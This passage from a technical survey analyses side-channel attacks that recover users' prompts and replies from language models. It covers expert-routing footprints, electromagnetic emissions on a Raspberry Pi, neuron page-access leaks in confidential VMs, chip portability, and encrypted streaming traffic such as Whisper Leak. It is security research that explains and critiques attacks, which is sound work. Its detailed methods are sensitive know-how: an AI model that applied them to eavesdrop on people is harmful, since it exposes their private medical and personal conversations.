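Accuracy averages 92.3% when the profiling text and the victim's text cover the same subject, and 75.8% when they don't. In a 100-token reply, that means about 8 wrong tokens in the first case and 24 in the second. A reader could often still work out the topic with 24 wrong tokens, but errors would be common in the specialised words that interest an attacker.

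Ding and colleagues attribute the drop to missing knowledge of domain-specific tokens. A logistic regression classifier can only output tokens that occurred in its training data, so these results combine the effect of a changed context with the effect of secret tokens that were absent from the profiling text. Consistent with this explanation, the profile that transferred best was made from the general data set, which has 39,867 different tokens, about twice as many as either of the others. But vocabulary size can't be the only factor, since the medical set has more different tokens than the financial set (20,681 against 17,832) and yet worked less well on general replies.

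Tokens missing from the profile also seem too rare to explain the whole loss. If a medical profile recovered 93.6% of the tokens it knew in general replies and none of the others, unknown tokens would have to make up about 28% of the text to bring overall recovery down to 67.8%. At least 19,186 of the general set's tokens are absent from the medical set, but most of these are probably rare words that make up a much smaller share of running text. The rest of the loss would then come from familiar tokens that take different routes in a new context. Scoring known and unknown tokens separately would settle this, but Ding and colleagues do not report those figures.

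### What pooling the data sets shows

Combining the three data sets restored accuracy to between 91% and 93%. Ding and colleagues conclude that an attacker can improve performance by profiling several general data sets. However, the combined data always included the victim's own subject, which made up 28% of the tokens for financial replies, 33% for medical ones and 39% for general ones. The test shows that adding other subjects does little harm, changing accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 percentage points. One would have to train on two of the sets and test on the third to find out whether a broad profile works on a subject it doesn't contain.

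The theory leads one to expect this result. Ben-David and colleagues consider a learner who gives a weight $\alpha$ to the error on target examples and $1-\alpha$ to the error on source examples. The gap between this weighted error and the true target error is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda\right),$$

so differences between the two kinds of text matter less as the target's share grows. They also show that once there are enough target examples, source data stops being useful altogether. In their setting with product reviews, the threshold was about 3,130 examples. Each of Ding and colleagues' data sets has more than two million tokens, so the victim's own subject could account for nearly all of the pool's success.

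With pooling, one simple classifier had error rates of 7.4%, 8.3% and 8.6% on the three data sets. If we extend the definition of $\lambda$ to many classes, this means that $\lambda$, the combined error of the best classifier for two data sets, is at most about 17% for any pair. The same routing patterns can therefore identify tokens in all three subjects, and the drop to 76% reflects what the narrower profiles lacked, not a conflict between the subjects.

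A profile built from text on several subjects might also work better than any single mismatched profile, even if the victim's subject isn't among them. Ben-David and colleagues prove a bound for learning from several sources that depends on the distance between the target and the mixture of sources, and a mixture can resemble the target more closely than any single source does. An attacker who doesn't know what the victim will write about therefore has good reason to profile as broadly as possible, but no one has measured how well this works for expert routing when the subject is entirely new.

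### An electromagnetic attack on profiled words

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tested profiled and unprofiled words separately. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small dense model, on the processor of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. A probe held close to the circuit board recorded electromagnetic emissions, so the attacker must be physically near the device but doesn't need access to its software.

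The attack targets the last calculation before each token of the reply. By then the model has condensed the preceding text into a hidden state $h$, a vector of 2,048 numbers. It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ with one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

$$z = W h.$$

The result $z$ contains a score for every token, and the model uses these scores to choose the next token. The model performs the same operations for every token, but the numbers in $h$ affect the emissions.

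Alhalawani and colleagues chose 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer", "HIV" and "depression". A fixed prompt told the model to say "hello" and one of the words, so the chosen word was always the second token of the reply. They recorded 2,415 traces per word, 120,750 in all, and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. During recording they fixed the processor's speed and used a hardware signal to mark the start of the calculation, which an attacker would have to do without.

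They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image of how strong each frequency is over time, and used these images to train a neural network already trained to recognise photographs. It identified the right word 97.2% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and the right word was among its first five guesses 99.95% of the time. Networks given the raw traces identified the right word only 5% to 7% of the time, even with more than a billion weights. An assessor who tried only the raw-trace networks would have wrongly concluded that the device hardly leaked.

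| Training traces per word | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 50 words | 66.1% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% |
| Choosing among all 128,256 tokens | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.6% | 89.9% | 94.3% |

A few hundred traces per word are enough to choose among 50 words. At 250 traces per token, extending that method to the whole vocabulary would take about 32 million traces. Alhalawani and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the hidden state $h$ from the trace. Multiplying the estimate by $W$, which is public, ranks every token in the vocabulary. The last row of the table uses this method, but its 94.3% applies only to the 50 profiled words.

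### False confidence on unprofiled words

Alhalawani and colleagues then tested the 50-word classifier on traces of words it hadn't been trained on. Its confidence was lower for random English words and for words that language models use often, but for new medical words it was often as high as for the words it was trained on. An attacker therefore can't rely on high confidence to rule out a medical word that is missing from the list.

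This happens because the classifier's probabilities for the 50 words always add up to 1. If an unknown word's trace is more like "cancer" than like the other 49 words, "cancer" can receive a probability near 1 even if the resemblance is poor.

Suppose an attacker uses the Gaussian templates from the first section on traces with 40 features, so that a trace's squared distance from the correct template should average 40. An unknown word produces a trace with squared distances of 100 and 120 from the two nearest templates. Neither fits, but the nearer one is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other, so its share of the probability exceeds 99.99%. An attacker who also checked the distance itself could reject the trace. Alhalawani and colleagues did not test such a check on their classifier.

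An attack's wrong prediction can still reveal something private. Alhalawani and colleagues point out that a confident but incorrect prediction of a medical word suggests that the user is discussing a medical topic.

### Ranking words that the profile lacks

The network that estimates the hidden state can in principle identify any token, including tokens that were not profiled. Alhalawani and colleagues tested it on 25 words left out of the training data. In the first version, the right token had a median rank of 1,327 out of 128,256 and was in the top 100 for 11.8% of traces.

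The problem was that the network mostly learned a large component shared by all the hidden states. When Alhalawani and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state before training, the median rank of the correct token improved to 443, and the correct token was in the top 100 for 28.7% of traces. They then changed the training goal so that the correct token had to outrank the entire vocabulary, not just the other profiled words. This improved the median rank to 54 and the top-100 rate to 67.0%.

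The network still could not identify the exact words. In the version with the 67.0% rate, the right token was never among the top five guesses. Training with a different goal put it in the top five for 7.3% of traces, but in the top 100 for only 28.2%. The wrong guesses could still be related to the right word. After the average was removed, for example, the guesses for "clinic" included "doctor" and "patient". An attacker would learn the general subject and could perhaps use the rest of the sentence to choose among the guesses.

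The 67.0% figure is rough because it depends on only 25 words, and traces of the same word probably get similar ranks. Unprofiled words from the medical domain also ranked better than others. Alhalawani and colleagues do not compare the results with a fixed list of 100 common medical words, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the individual trace rather than a general tendency to guess medical terms.

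### How much the prompt matters

Alhalawani and colleagues tested whether the hidden state depends mainly on the word or on the prompt by computing it for the 50 words in 17 differently phrased prompts. They compared the hidden states by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.822 for the same word in different prompts, 0.712 for different words in the same prompt, and 0.596 when both differed.

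These averages allow a rough additive breakdown like the one for expert load. Suppose each hidden state, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a common part, a part from the word, a part from the prompt and a remainder specific to the combination, all unrelated to one another. The squared lengths of these parts are then

| Part | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all | 0.596 | 59.6% |
| Word | 0.822 − 0.596 | 22.6% |
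| Prompt | 0.712 − 0.596 | 11.6% |
| Combination of word and prompt | remainder | 6.2% |

The word contributes about twice as much as the prompt. The last row reflects the model processing a word differently in a different context, which is the smallest effect here. But all 17 prompts were instructions to repeat the same word in the same position, so the prompt and the combination would probably have larger shares in ordinary conversation. The analysis also uses the model's exact hidden states rather than estimates from emissions. The 97.2% and 94.3% come from a single prompt, and Alhalawani and colleagues report no accuracy for a classifier trained on one prompt and tested on another.

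They did use a changed phrasing in a further attack, which reconstructs the user's prompt from the estimated hidden state. They trained a language model on about 2.55 million prompts and the hidden states they produce. Collecting this data required only a copy of Llama, with no emissions. They excluded all 17 of their own prompts from the training data. The reconstructions contained the exact keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests, and their average similarity in meaning to the originals was 0.82. Some errors were truncated words, such as "influen" for "influenza", while others changed the meaning, such as "sleep" for "sadness".

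The test cannot show that the attack is as general as the similarity score suggests. Every test prompt told the model to say "hello" and one keyword, so an attack that always output an instruction of that kind would score well regardless of the trace. The training data also included 136,000 prompts made from generic templates, which may have contained close paraphrases of the test prompts. The keyword rate is better evidence, but it applies only to words for which the attacker already had thousands of labelled traces.

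## When the victim's model, software or hardware differs

An attacker who correctly guesses what kind of text the victim writes may still have profiled the wrong model, software or hardware. Some mismatches change the footprint that a text produces, so the classifier receives patterns it wasn't trained on. Others change only the measurements, and the attack then fails earlier, at the translation step, which turns a trace into an estimated footprint.

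| What differs | What changes for the same text | Step that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The weights, and so which experts or neurons run | Classifier |
| Quantization | Choices between nearly tied experts, and the model's size in memory | Both |
| Routing settings | The number of experts per token, or their numbering | Classifier |
| Library version | The order and grouping of operations | Translation |
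| Processor or graphics card | Timing, caches and emissions | Translation |
| Sensor position | The strength and shape of the signal | Translation |
| Session | The location of the model's data in memory | Translation |

Quantization may harm the translation more than the classifier. Rounding only occasionally changes which experts run, but the GPU channel for the expert sequence resolves memory only to 32-megabyte blocks. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, the 64 experts of a layer were spread over 65 such blocks. If the victim stored each weight in a quarter as many bits, about four experts would fit into each block, and the channel could narrow an active expert down only to a small group.

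A different number of experts per token is easy to notice. If the victim changes the setting from six to four, the attacker sees four experts run for each token and can profile their own copy again with the same setting. Renumbering the experts is harder to detect. An operator can shuffle the experts and the router's outputs in the same way without changing the model's answers, but a classifier trained on the original numbering would then mistake one expert for another. Nuriyev and Kulp list such permutations among the changes that could reduce their decoder's accuracy, but did not test them. An attacker might be able to undo the shuffle by matching the most frequently used experts in the traces with those in their own copy.

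### Keeping the hardware out of the profile

Let $F_M(w)$ be the footprint that model $M$ produces for text $w$, and let $T_D$ describe how device $D$ turns a footprint into measurements. The attacker's trace is then

$$x = T_D\big(F_M(w)\big) + \text{noise}.$$

A classifier trained on raw traces learns the effects of $T_D$ and $F_M$ together, so a change in either can make it useless. Gulmezoglu, Tol and colleagues (2018) built such an attack in *Undermining User Privacy on Mobile Devices Using AI*. A malicious phone app monitored the processor's shared cache and identified with 98% accuracy which of 70 other apps was running. The attacker trains the classifier on cache measurements from their own phone, and Gulmezoglu and colleagues specify that this phone's processor should be identical to the victim's.

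The classifiers that Ding and colleagues trained learned only $F_M(w)$, which doesn't depend on the device, and worked on traces from both the CPU and the GPU. Hardware differences instead affect the translation step, which needs separate channels for each chip.

Those channels also depend on the software. The CPU channel for the expert load works because the library runs a layer's experts one after another. The GPU channel counts the threads in a function that the library calls once per expert. A library that merged the experts' work into one operation would probably remove both signals, even on the same hardware.

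Translation has one advantage over learning from raw traces, because the attacker knows what a valid footprint looks like. For example, the earlier prompt about a cold had the expert load (8, 8, 3, 1). If an expert needs 2 milliseconds per token on the attacker's processor and 3 on the victim's, the victim's experts run for 24, 24, 9 and 3 milliseconds. Dividing by 2 gives (12, 12, 4.5, 1.5), which must be wrong because loads are whole numbers, while dividing by 3 gives the true load. The attacker can therefore correct the scale without knowing any of the victim's texts, although noise would make the check less clear.

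Ding and colleagues used a single workstation, so they do not report how well a channel tuned on one processor works on a different processor model, or even on a second processor of the same model. They leave language models split between a CPU and a GPU, and newer language models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, to future work.

### A public model as a search tool

Jo and colleagues tested an attack where the victim's model can differ from the attacker's copy. The victim runs a language model in one of Intel's confidential virtual machines. The attacker controls the host computer and has the public weights of the base model, but cannot send prompts to the victim's model. The victim may have adapted the base model privately.

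The leak comes from a shortcut in PowerInfer, a program for running language models. Each layer of a model contains a feed-forward network, which multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies an activation function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. If the activation function is ReLU, it outputs zero for many neurons, and PowerInfer saves time by not reading those neurons' weights in the second matrix.

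The weights for one neuron occupy 6 or 8 kilobytes in the models tested, more than a 4-kilobyte page of memory. The host can detect when the virtual machine uses a page, so it learns whether each neuron was active for each token. PowerInfer carries out this multiplication one token at a time, even during prefill, so the attacker gets a separate pattern for each prompt token. Jo and colleagues call the channel deterministic because the attacker observes whether a page was used and doesn't have to interpret noisy timings. The attacker also learns where the weights are in that session by watching the model load.

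Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed the model by 33% to 114%, which a victim might notice. Jo and colleagues therefore selected up to 100 of these neurons, each time adding the one that contributed the most new information on about 135,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. This reduced the slowdown to between 3.7% and 7.2%.

The attack doesn't need a trained classifier, because the attacker can compute the pattern for any candidate token on their own copy. To recover the token at position $i$, they give the public model the text recovered so far and rank the whole vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next. They then go down the list, run the first layer for each candidate, and accept the first one whose pattern matches the observed bits. If $B_i$ is the observed pattern and $B(v)$ is the pattern for candidate $v$ after the recovered text, the result is

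$$\hat{x}_i = \underset{v\,:\,B(v)=B_i}{\arg\max}\; P(v \mid \hat{x}_1,\dots,\hat{x}_{i-1}).$$

Jo and colleagues measured accuracy with BLEU, which scores the overlap of short word sequences and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. With 100 neurons and an unmodified base model, the score exceeded 0.95 for all five models on all five collections of text. Four of the models needed about 30 neurons, while OPT-6.7b needed at least 80.

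OPT needs more neurons because its neurons are rarely active. In the model with the sparsest activity, an average neuron fires for 1.48% of tokens, which gives at most 0.11 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a neuron that fires half the time. A hundred such neurons carry at most 11 bits in total, but distinguishing all 50,272 tokens in OPT's vocabulary takes 15.6 bits. This is consistent with the score below 0.1 that 100 randomly chosen neurons gave on OPT. When the bits don't identify the token, the search picks one that the language model rates as likely. With 40 neurons, it reconstructed the date "19 April 1984" in one prompt as "19 April 2001".

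### The test with a private adapter

Jo and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. The number $r$ is the adapter's rank, which was 8 here. For $d = 4{,}096$, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, or 0.4% of the 16.8 million in $W$. The researchers applied adapters only to the attention layers and trained them for two epochs to write personalised news headlines.

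The attacker knew only the base model and searched with it as before. On a collection of airline reviews, four of the five models reached a BLEU score of at least 0.9845 with 200 monitored neurons. The fifth, OPT-6.7b, reached 0.9103 with 400.

These scores give approximate error rates. BLEU usually averages the accuracy of sequences of one to four tokens. If each token is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others, the score is about $(1-e)^{2.5}$. A score of 0.9845 then corresponds to about 6 wrong tokens in 1,000, and 0.9103 to about 37, so most of the text was readable even in the worst case.

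Jo and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning largely preserves both the first layer's activations and the base model's ranking of likely next tokens. The position of the adapters makes the first of these especially plausible. Leaving out normalisation, the first feed-forward network receives the token's original vector plus the output of the first attention layer. If the adapter changes that output by $\delta$, the input $a_j$ to neuron $j$ becomes

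$$a_j' = a_j + w_j \cdot \delta,$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's own set of weights, which the adapter doesn't touch. With ReLU, the observed bit changes only if the added term pushes $a_j$ across zero. A small $\delta$ does this only to neurons that were already close to the threshold. In later layers, the input also reflects the changes from every attention layer before it, so the bits there would probably be less stable.

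The match must also be exact, so we can estimate from the error rate how often the bits changed. If each bit flips with probability $p$, a pattern of 200 bits survives intact with probability $(1-p)^{200}$. An error rate of 6 tokens in 1,000 is possible only if $p$ is no more than about 1 in 32,000, so the adapter hardly changed the first layer.

### How far the result extends

The test therefore provides little evidence about what happens if fine-tuning disturbs the first layer. At a flip rate of 1 in 1,000, 82% of 200-bit patterns would survive unchanged, and at 1 in 100 only 13% would. Adapters on the feed-forward layers would change $w_j$ directly, and full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Jo and colleagues tested neither, nor did they try longer training or a higher rank. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a matrix can change, but not the size of the change. The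 choice of text may also have helped the attacker, because an adapter trained on headlines might alter the model's behaviour less on airline reviews than on other headlines.

Heavy fine-tuning might still not protect the victim, because an attacker could accept the candidate with the fewest mismatched bits instead of requiring a perfect match. At a flip rate of 1 in 100, the true token would differ from the observation in only about two of 200 bits, and many wrong tokens would differ in more. An assessor with a heavily fine-tuned model should try this search before treating the model as protected because exact matching fails.

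How the victim divides the work between chips affected the attack more than the adapter did. Jo and colleagues considered a system that keeps the more active half of the neurons on the GPU, where this attack cannot observe them, and runs the rest on the CPU. The attack still scored perfectly on three models with 50 neurons. With 400, it scored 0.9040 on Nemotron-3-8B but only 0.0296 on OPT-6.7b, because OPT-6.7b's most informative neurons were on the GPU.

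The attack also requires a particular software configuration. Llama-2-7b and Gemma-7b do not use ReLU, so with standard settings most of their activations are not zero and PowerInfer has little to skip. The researchers therefore added a step that sets the smaller half of each layer's activations to zero. A victim who used a different cut-off would produce different bits for the same text, and the attacker's copy would have to match that cut-off. The researchers also switched off a feature that predicts active neurons in advance.

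The adapter result doesn't carry over directly to mixture-of-experts models. Ding and colleagues used the routing in all 26 layers of DeepSeek-V2 Lite, and an adapter's effects would have accumulated by the later layers. A change in a router's scores alters which experts are selected when it exceeds the gap between the last expert selected and the first one rejected. An attacker could use only the early layers, but Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure how much accuracy their decoder would lose with fewer layers. Neither they nor Ding and colleagues report a test on a privately fine-tuned model.

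Transfer between model families is also untested. Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the attacker has a model from the victim's family, with the same tokenizer and routing configuration, and state that they did not evaluate cross-model transfer. Their decoder could not accept footprints from DeepSeek-V2 Lite without changes, because it is built for 24 layers of 32 experts and DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 layers of 64. The two models also have different vocabularies, and expert 5 in one does not correspond to expert 5 in the other. Two versions of one model would have footprints of the same shape, but it is unknown how well a decoder trained on one version would work on the other.

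A mismatch hardly matters when the victim's model has public weights, because the attacker can make a new profile. Profiling prompts on DeepSeek-V2 Lite took about an hour. When the weights are private, it becomes important whether a profile made on another model still works. Jo and colleagues propose that an attacker who can send prompts to a private model could record its patterns for chosen texts instead of computing them on a local copy, but they did not test this.

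### Differences between chips of the same type

Two copies of the same chip behave slightly differently because of variations in manufacturing, packaging and circuit boards. Most of the evidence on how much this affects profiling comes from attacks on cryptographic keys. *Mind the Portability* (Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2020) found that ignoring such differences can easily overstate an attack's efficiency by a factor of ten. If efficiency means the number of traces required, an attack that seems to need 10 traces might need 100. An attacker may be able to collect 100 traces when the key is fixed, but a prompt usually provides only one.

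In *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack* (2019), Golder, Das and colleagues measured the power consumption of 30 microcontrollers of the same type from two production batches. The chips ran AES, a standard cipher, and the researchers trained a neural network to identify one byte of the key from a single power trace. When they trained it on four chips, its accuracy on some of the others was only about 8%, which is 20 times the chance level of 0.4% but far too low for a reliable attack.

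Principal component analysis improved the result by replacing the individual readings in a trace with weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. Together with training on several chips, this raised accuracy to at least 89.2% on every chip and 99.4% on average. The average covers all 30 chips, including those used for training, so the figure for the worst chip is more informative.

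Electromagnetic emissions vary more between devices than power consumption does. In *EM-X-DL*, Danial, Das and colleagues (2020) measured the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the variation caused by the secret with all other variation. On a single chip, the ratio was similar for power and emissions. Across seven chips together, it was about 90 for power (19.6 decibels) but only 2 for emissions (3.1 decibels).

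Danial and colleagues trained on ten chips, with 100,000 traces from each, and tested on ten others. They reached about 91% accuracy, compared with more than 99% on a chip used for training. But each "single trace" was the average of 20 measurements, which an attacker can't collect from a prompt sent only once.

How the traces were prepared also affected how well the profile transferred. Principal component analysis and two other methods gave about 91% on new chips. Spectrograms gave only 74.6%, although they had worked well on the training chips. The electromagnetic attack on a language model in the previous section got its best results from spectrograms, so its 97.2% may be a poor guide to accuracy on another board.

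The choice of training chips mattered too. With random sets of six, average accuracy was about 60% and ranged from 10% to 75% depending on the set (a figure caption gives 30% as the lower end). Danial and colleagues therefore first take a few measurements from many chips, then repeatedly add to the training set the chip whose average readings are furthest from those of the chips already chosen. This set covers more of the variation than a random one of the same size.

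### Moving the probe

A difference in the position of an electromagnetic probe can matter as much as a difference in the chip. For *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (Bursztein, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory in Munich and another in Zurich measured the same type of chip with separate equipment. The Zurich team positioned its probe by eye, using a photograph of the Munich set-up. Both teams recorded AES encryptions at 121 positions, half a millimetre apart, and at two distances from the chip.

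The measure of success was the average rank of the correct byte value among all 256, which is 127.5 for random guessing. A network trained in one laboratory still detected leakage in the other, but it performed considerably worse than on the chip it was trained on.

Bursztein and colleagues then compared two ways of choosing the training data. They trained one network on many probe positions with detectable leakage, and the other on about five times as much data from only the single best position. On the other laboratory's chip, the single-position network found significant leakage at just one point of the grid, while the many-position network found it over a wider area. The single-position network was better only at its training position on the chip it was trained on. An evaluation that never moves the probe would therefore make the less portable network look better.

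Training on more positions did not always help. On public recordings from the same type of chip, training on nine positions instead of one improved the average rank from 91 to 73 with the same amount of data, but with six or seven positions the network did no better than guessing. On public recordings from a different type of chip, nine positions improved the rank from 68 to 30. Small differences in the chip can also matter. One laboratory at first used a variant whose part number differed only in its last few characters, and the researchers confirmed that the two variants leaked differently.

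### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What the attacker needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several profiling devices | Several copies of the victim's device, or several probe positions | Covers only the kinds of variation in the set |
| Normalisation | Enough victim traces to estimate their average and spread | Corrects only simple differences |
| Unlabelled victim traces | Measurements of the victim before the profile is complete | Can confuse differences in text with differences in hardware |
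| Simulated variation | A few devices and a model of how devices differ | Can lose information that real devices provide |

In *s-MDM*, Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) compared the first and last of these remedies. They used AES_PTv2, an existing collection of traces from circuit boards running AES, and trained a generative model on traces from two nominally identical boards to produce traces like those of additional, imaginary boards. They then attacked traces from another board of the same type and from a board called Piñata, which has a different layout and whose traces record power consumption instead of electromagnetic emissions. The table gives the average rank of the correct key byte, counted from 0, with three runs for Piñata. Guessing gives 127.5.

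| Profile made from | Same type of board | Piñata |
|---|---|---|
| One board | 18.4 | 36.3, 18.0, 17.0 |
| Two boards | 0.0 | 25.5, 1.0, 235.5 |
| Three boards | 0.0 | 146.4, 239.1, 243.8 |
| Two boards and simulated variation | 5.7 | 0.4, 0.7, 3.3 |

On the board of the same type, profiles built from real devices did better. The profile from three devices recovered the key byte in 109 traces and the one from two devices in 586, while the profile with simulated variation did not reliably recover it. On Piñata the order was reversed. The third real board made the results worse, probably because it added information about one type of board and none about other types. A rank of 244 is much worse than guessing, so the classifier had found a real pattern in the traces but applied it in reverse. Someone guessing a prompt usually can't test the guess, so they could believe the wrong answer.

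Sayadi and colleagues stress that their method needs no traces from the victim for training. But they cut each board's traces to a window around the point of strongest leakage, and an attacker would first have to find that point on the victim's board. Their evidence also comes from only one unusual board.

*Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), which describes eavesdropping on sound through the data a phone's camera records about its own operation, takes simulation further. Recordings from a few phones cover only those phones, so the attack uses a physical model of how cases and motion sensors vibrate across a continuous range of possible devices. The attacker must understand the physics well enough to simulate it, which is easier for a vibrating phone than for a processor with undocumented caches.

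Normalisation is much simpler. If $\bar{x}_D$ and $s_D$ are the average and standard deviation of a reading on device $D$, the attacker uses

$$x' = \frac{x - \bar{x}_D}{s_D}.$$

Normalisation removes the difference between two devices if one gives readings that are 20% higher than the other's, or higher by a constant amount. It cannot correct a difference that varies from one operation to another. Bursztein and colleagues cite earlier work in which normalisation considerably improved template attacks across devices. They also describe a more flexible method, in which the attacker adjusts a trained network until it represents the victim's unlabelled traces and the profiling traces similarly. This is meant to reduce the divergence term in the bound from the previous section.

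Someone who can observe a language model for a while will collect plenty of unlabelled traces, but their average may reflect the victim's prompts as well as the hardware. With a cipher, the attacker can usually expect the processed bytes to be equally varied on both devices, so any difference in the averages comes from the hardware. But if the victim of an attack on a language model writes only about asthma, while the profile covers 116 illnesses, the averages differ partly because of the device and partly because of asthma. Subtracting the average to correct for the device then also removes the information the attacker wanted. For expert loads, the requirement that every load be a whole number is a safer basis for calibration, since it holds whatever the victim writes about.

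## Profiling a hosted service through its encrypted traffic

An attacker can profile a commercial chatbot by opening an account, sending it questions and recording the encrypted packets that come back. They usually can't obtain the model's weights or run a program on the provider's servers, but this method requires neither. Since they know what they asked, every recording is a labelled example for training a classifier. In the attack phase, they record another customer's packets and run the classifier on those. This requires a position on the network path, such as that of an internet provider, a government agency or another user of the same Wi-Fi network, but no access to the victim's computer or the server.

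A profile made this way matches the victim's model, software and hardware even if the attacker doesn't know what they are, but only until the provider changes one of them. The attacker also has to train a separate classifier for each provider, which *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists among the method's drawbacks.

### Why streaming exposes the reply

Chat services stream their replies, which means that they send each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model has produced it. TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, hides what a packet contains but not how long it is:

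$$\text{size of encrypted data} = \text{size of original data} + C,$$

where $C$ is a small constant. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, found that packets from DeepSeek's web chatbot carried 102 bytes of fixed data besides the text. A packet of 107 bytes therefore contained five characters.

The arrival times show how long each step took and which tokens arrived together. If the service uses speculative decoding, this grouping depends on the text. In the terms used for other side channels, the packet sizes and times are the trace, and the footprint is the sequence of token lengths and the number of tokens produced at each step.

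Almost all the information in the encrypted traffic is about the reply. The user's question is sent in a single burst before the reply starts, and its packets reveal little more than its length. The attacker infers the question from the traffic pattern of the reply, so the attack works best when similar questions produce similar replies.

### The first attacks in 2024

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, reconstructed replies from token lengths alone. Some services sent the whole reply so far with each new token, so the length $t_i$ of token $i$ was the difference between two successive message sizes:

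$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|.$$

Many sentences fit the same sequence of lengths. If an attacker knows only that a sentence has the form "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun, there are almost 800,000 possibilities. So the researchers trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into likely sentences. They could calculate the lengths from the text itself, so they trained the model on a public collection of GPT-4 replies without recording any traffic.

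On 10,000 test replies, the model recovered the topic of the opening segment 54.5% of the time and its exact wording 13.8% of the time. Over all segments, the topic rate was 38%. A topic counted as recovered if the reconstruction's similarity in meaning to the original, scored automatically, was above 0.5. "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on sleep patterns" met this threshold, although the original sentence was about liver function. ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude were among the vulnerable services at the time.

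In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the time gaps between packets instead. In their simplest test, they sent each of two prompts about 100 times, modelled the distribution of gaps for each, and used these models to infer which prompt a victim had sent. They limited replies to 150 tokens so that the total length would not reveal the prompt. On open-source systems, they could tell medical from coding conversations with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could distinguish specific messages or identify the user's language. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) later combined timing with packet sizes.

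### Whisper Leak

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers had a language model write 100 variants of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and they sent each variant 100 times to 28 models from major providers. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora once each. They added extra spaces to make every query unique, so providers could not answer from stored results. They used 80 of the variants for training and validation and the other 20 for testing, and randomly chose a new split for each of five trials.

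They trained three types of classifier on packet sizes, arrival times or both. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises this trade-off in one number, which is 100% for a perfect classifier.

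For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier had an AUPRC of at least 98.0%. (The paper's text gives 17, but the detailed results support only 13.) The lowest score was 71.2%. The table shows some of the results, including the precision that the researchers projected for an eavesdropper who sees 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering.

| Service | Tokens per packet | AUPRC | Precision at 5% recall | At 20% recall | At 50% recall |
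|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 Plus (Alibaba) | 4.4 | 99.1% | 100% | 100% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 1.0 | 93.4% | 100% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 6.0 | 91.2% | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 55.3 | 83.5% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 2.2 | 71.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

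Seventeen models had a projected precision of 100% at 20% recall, and eight still had it at 50% recall. McDonald and Bar Or calculated these projections by measuring how often the classifier wrongly flagged an unrelated question in the test set, then scaling that rate up to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target. Several models share a projected precision of 10.5%, which a single false alarm among about 2,343 unrelated questions (a fifth of the Quora questions) would produce. A projected precision of 100% therefore appears to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of that size. Such a sample can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to 9%. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

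The test questions differed from the training questions only in wording. "Is money laundering a crime?" might be in the training set and "Is money laundering illegal?" in the test set, and both would probably get similar answers. The unrelated questions were about subjects such as rainbows and coding courses. None were about tax evasion or insider trading, so the classifier might have learned to recognise any question about whether something is illegal.

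The researchers collected 121,111 recordings from GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud, and all three classifiers improved as the training set grew. The attack also worked better against GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano on OpenAI's service than on Microsoft's, with AUPRC 5 to 8 percentage points higher for each model. An assessor therefore can't rely on results for the same model at another provider.

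### How sampling randomness weakens a profile

With the same weights and text, a model's routing is almost fixed, but its reply usually isn't. At each step the model gives every token $v$ a score $z_v$ and draws the next token at random with probability

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

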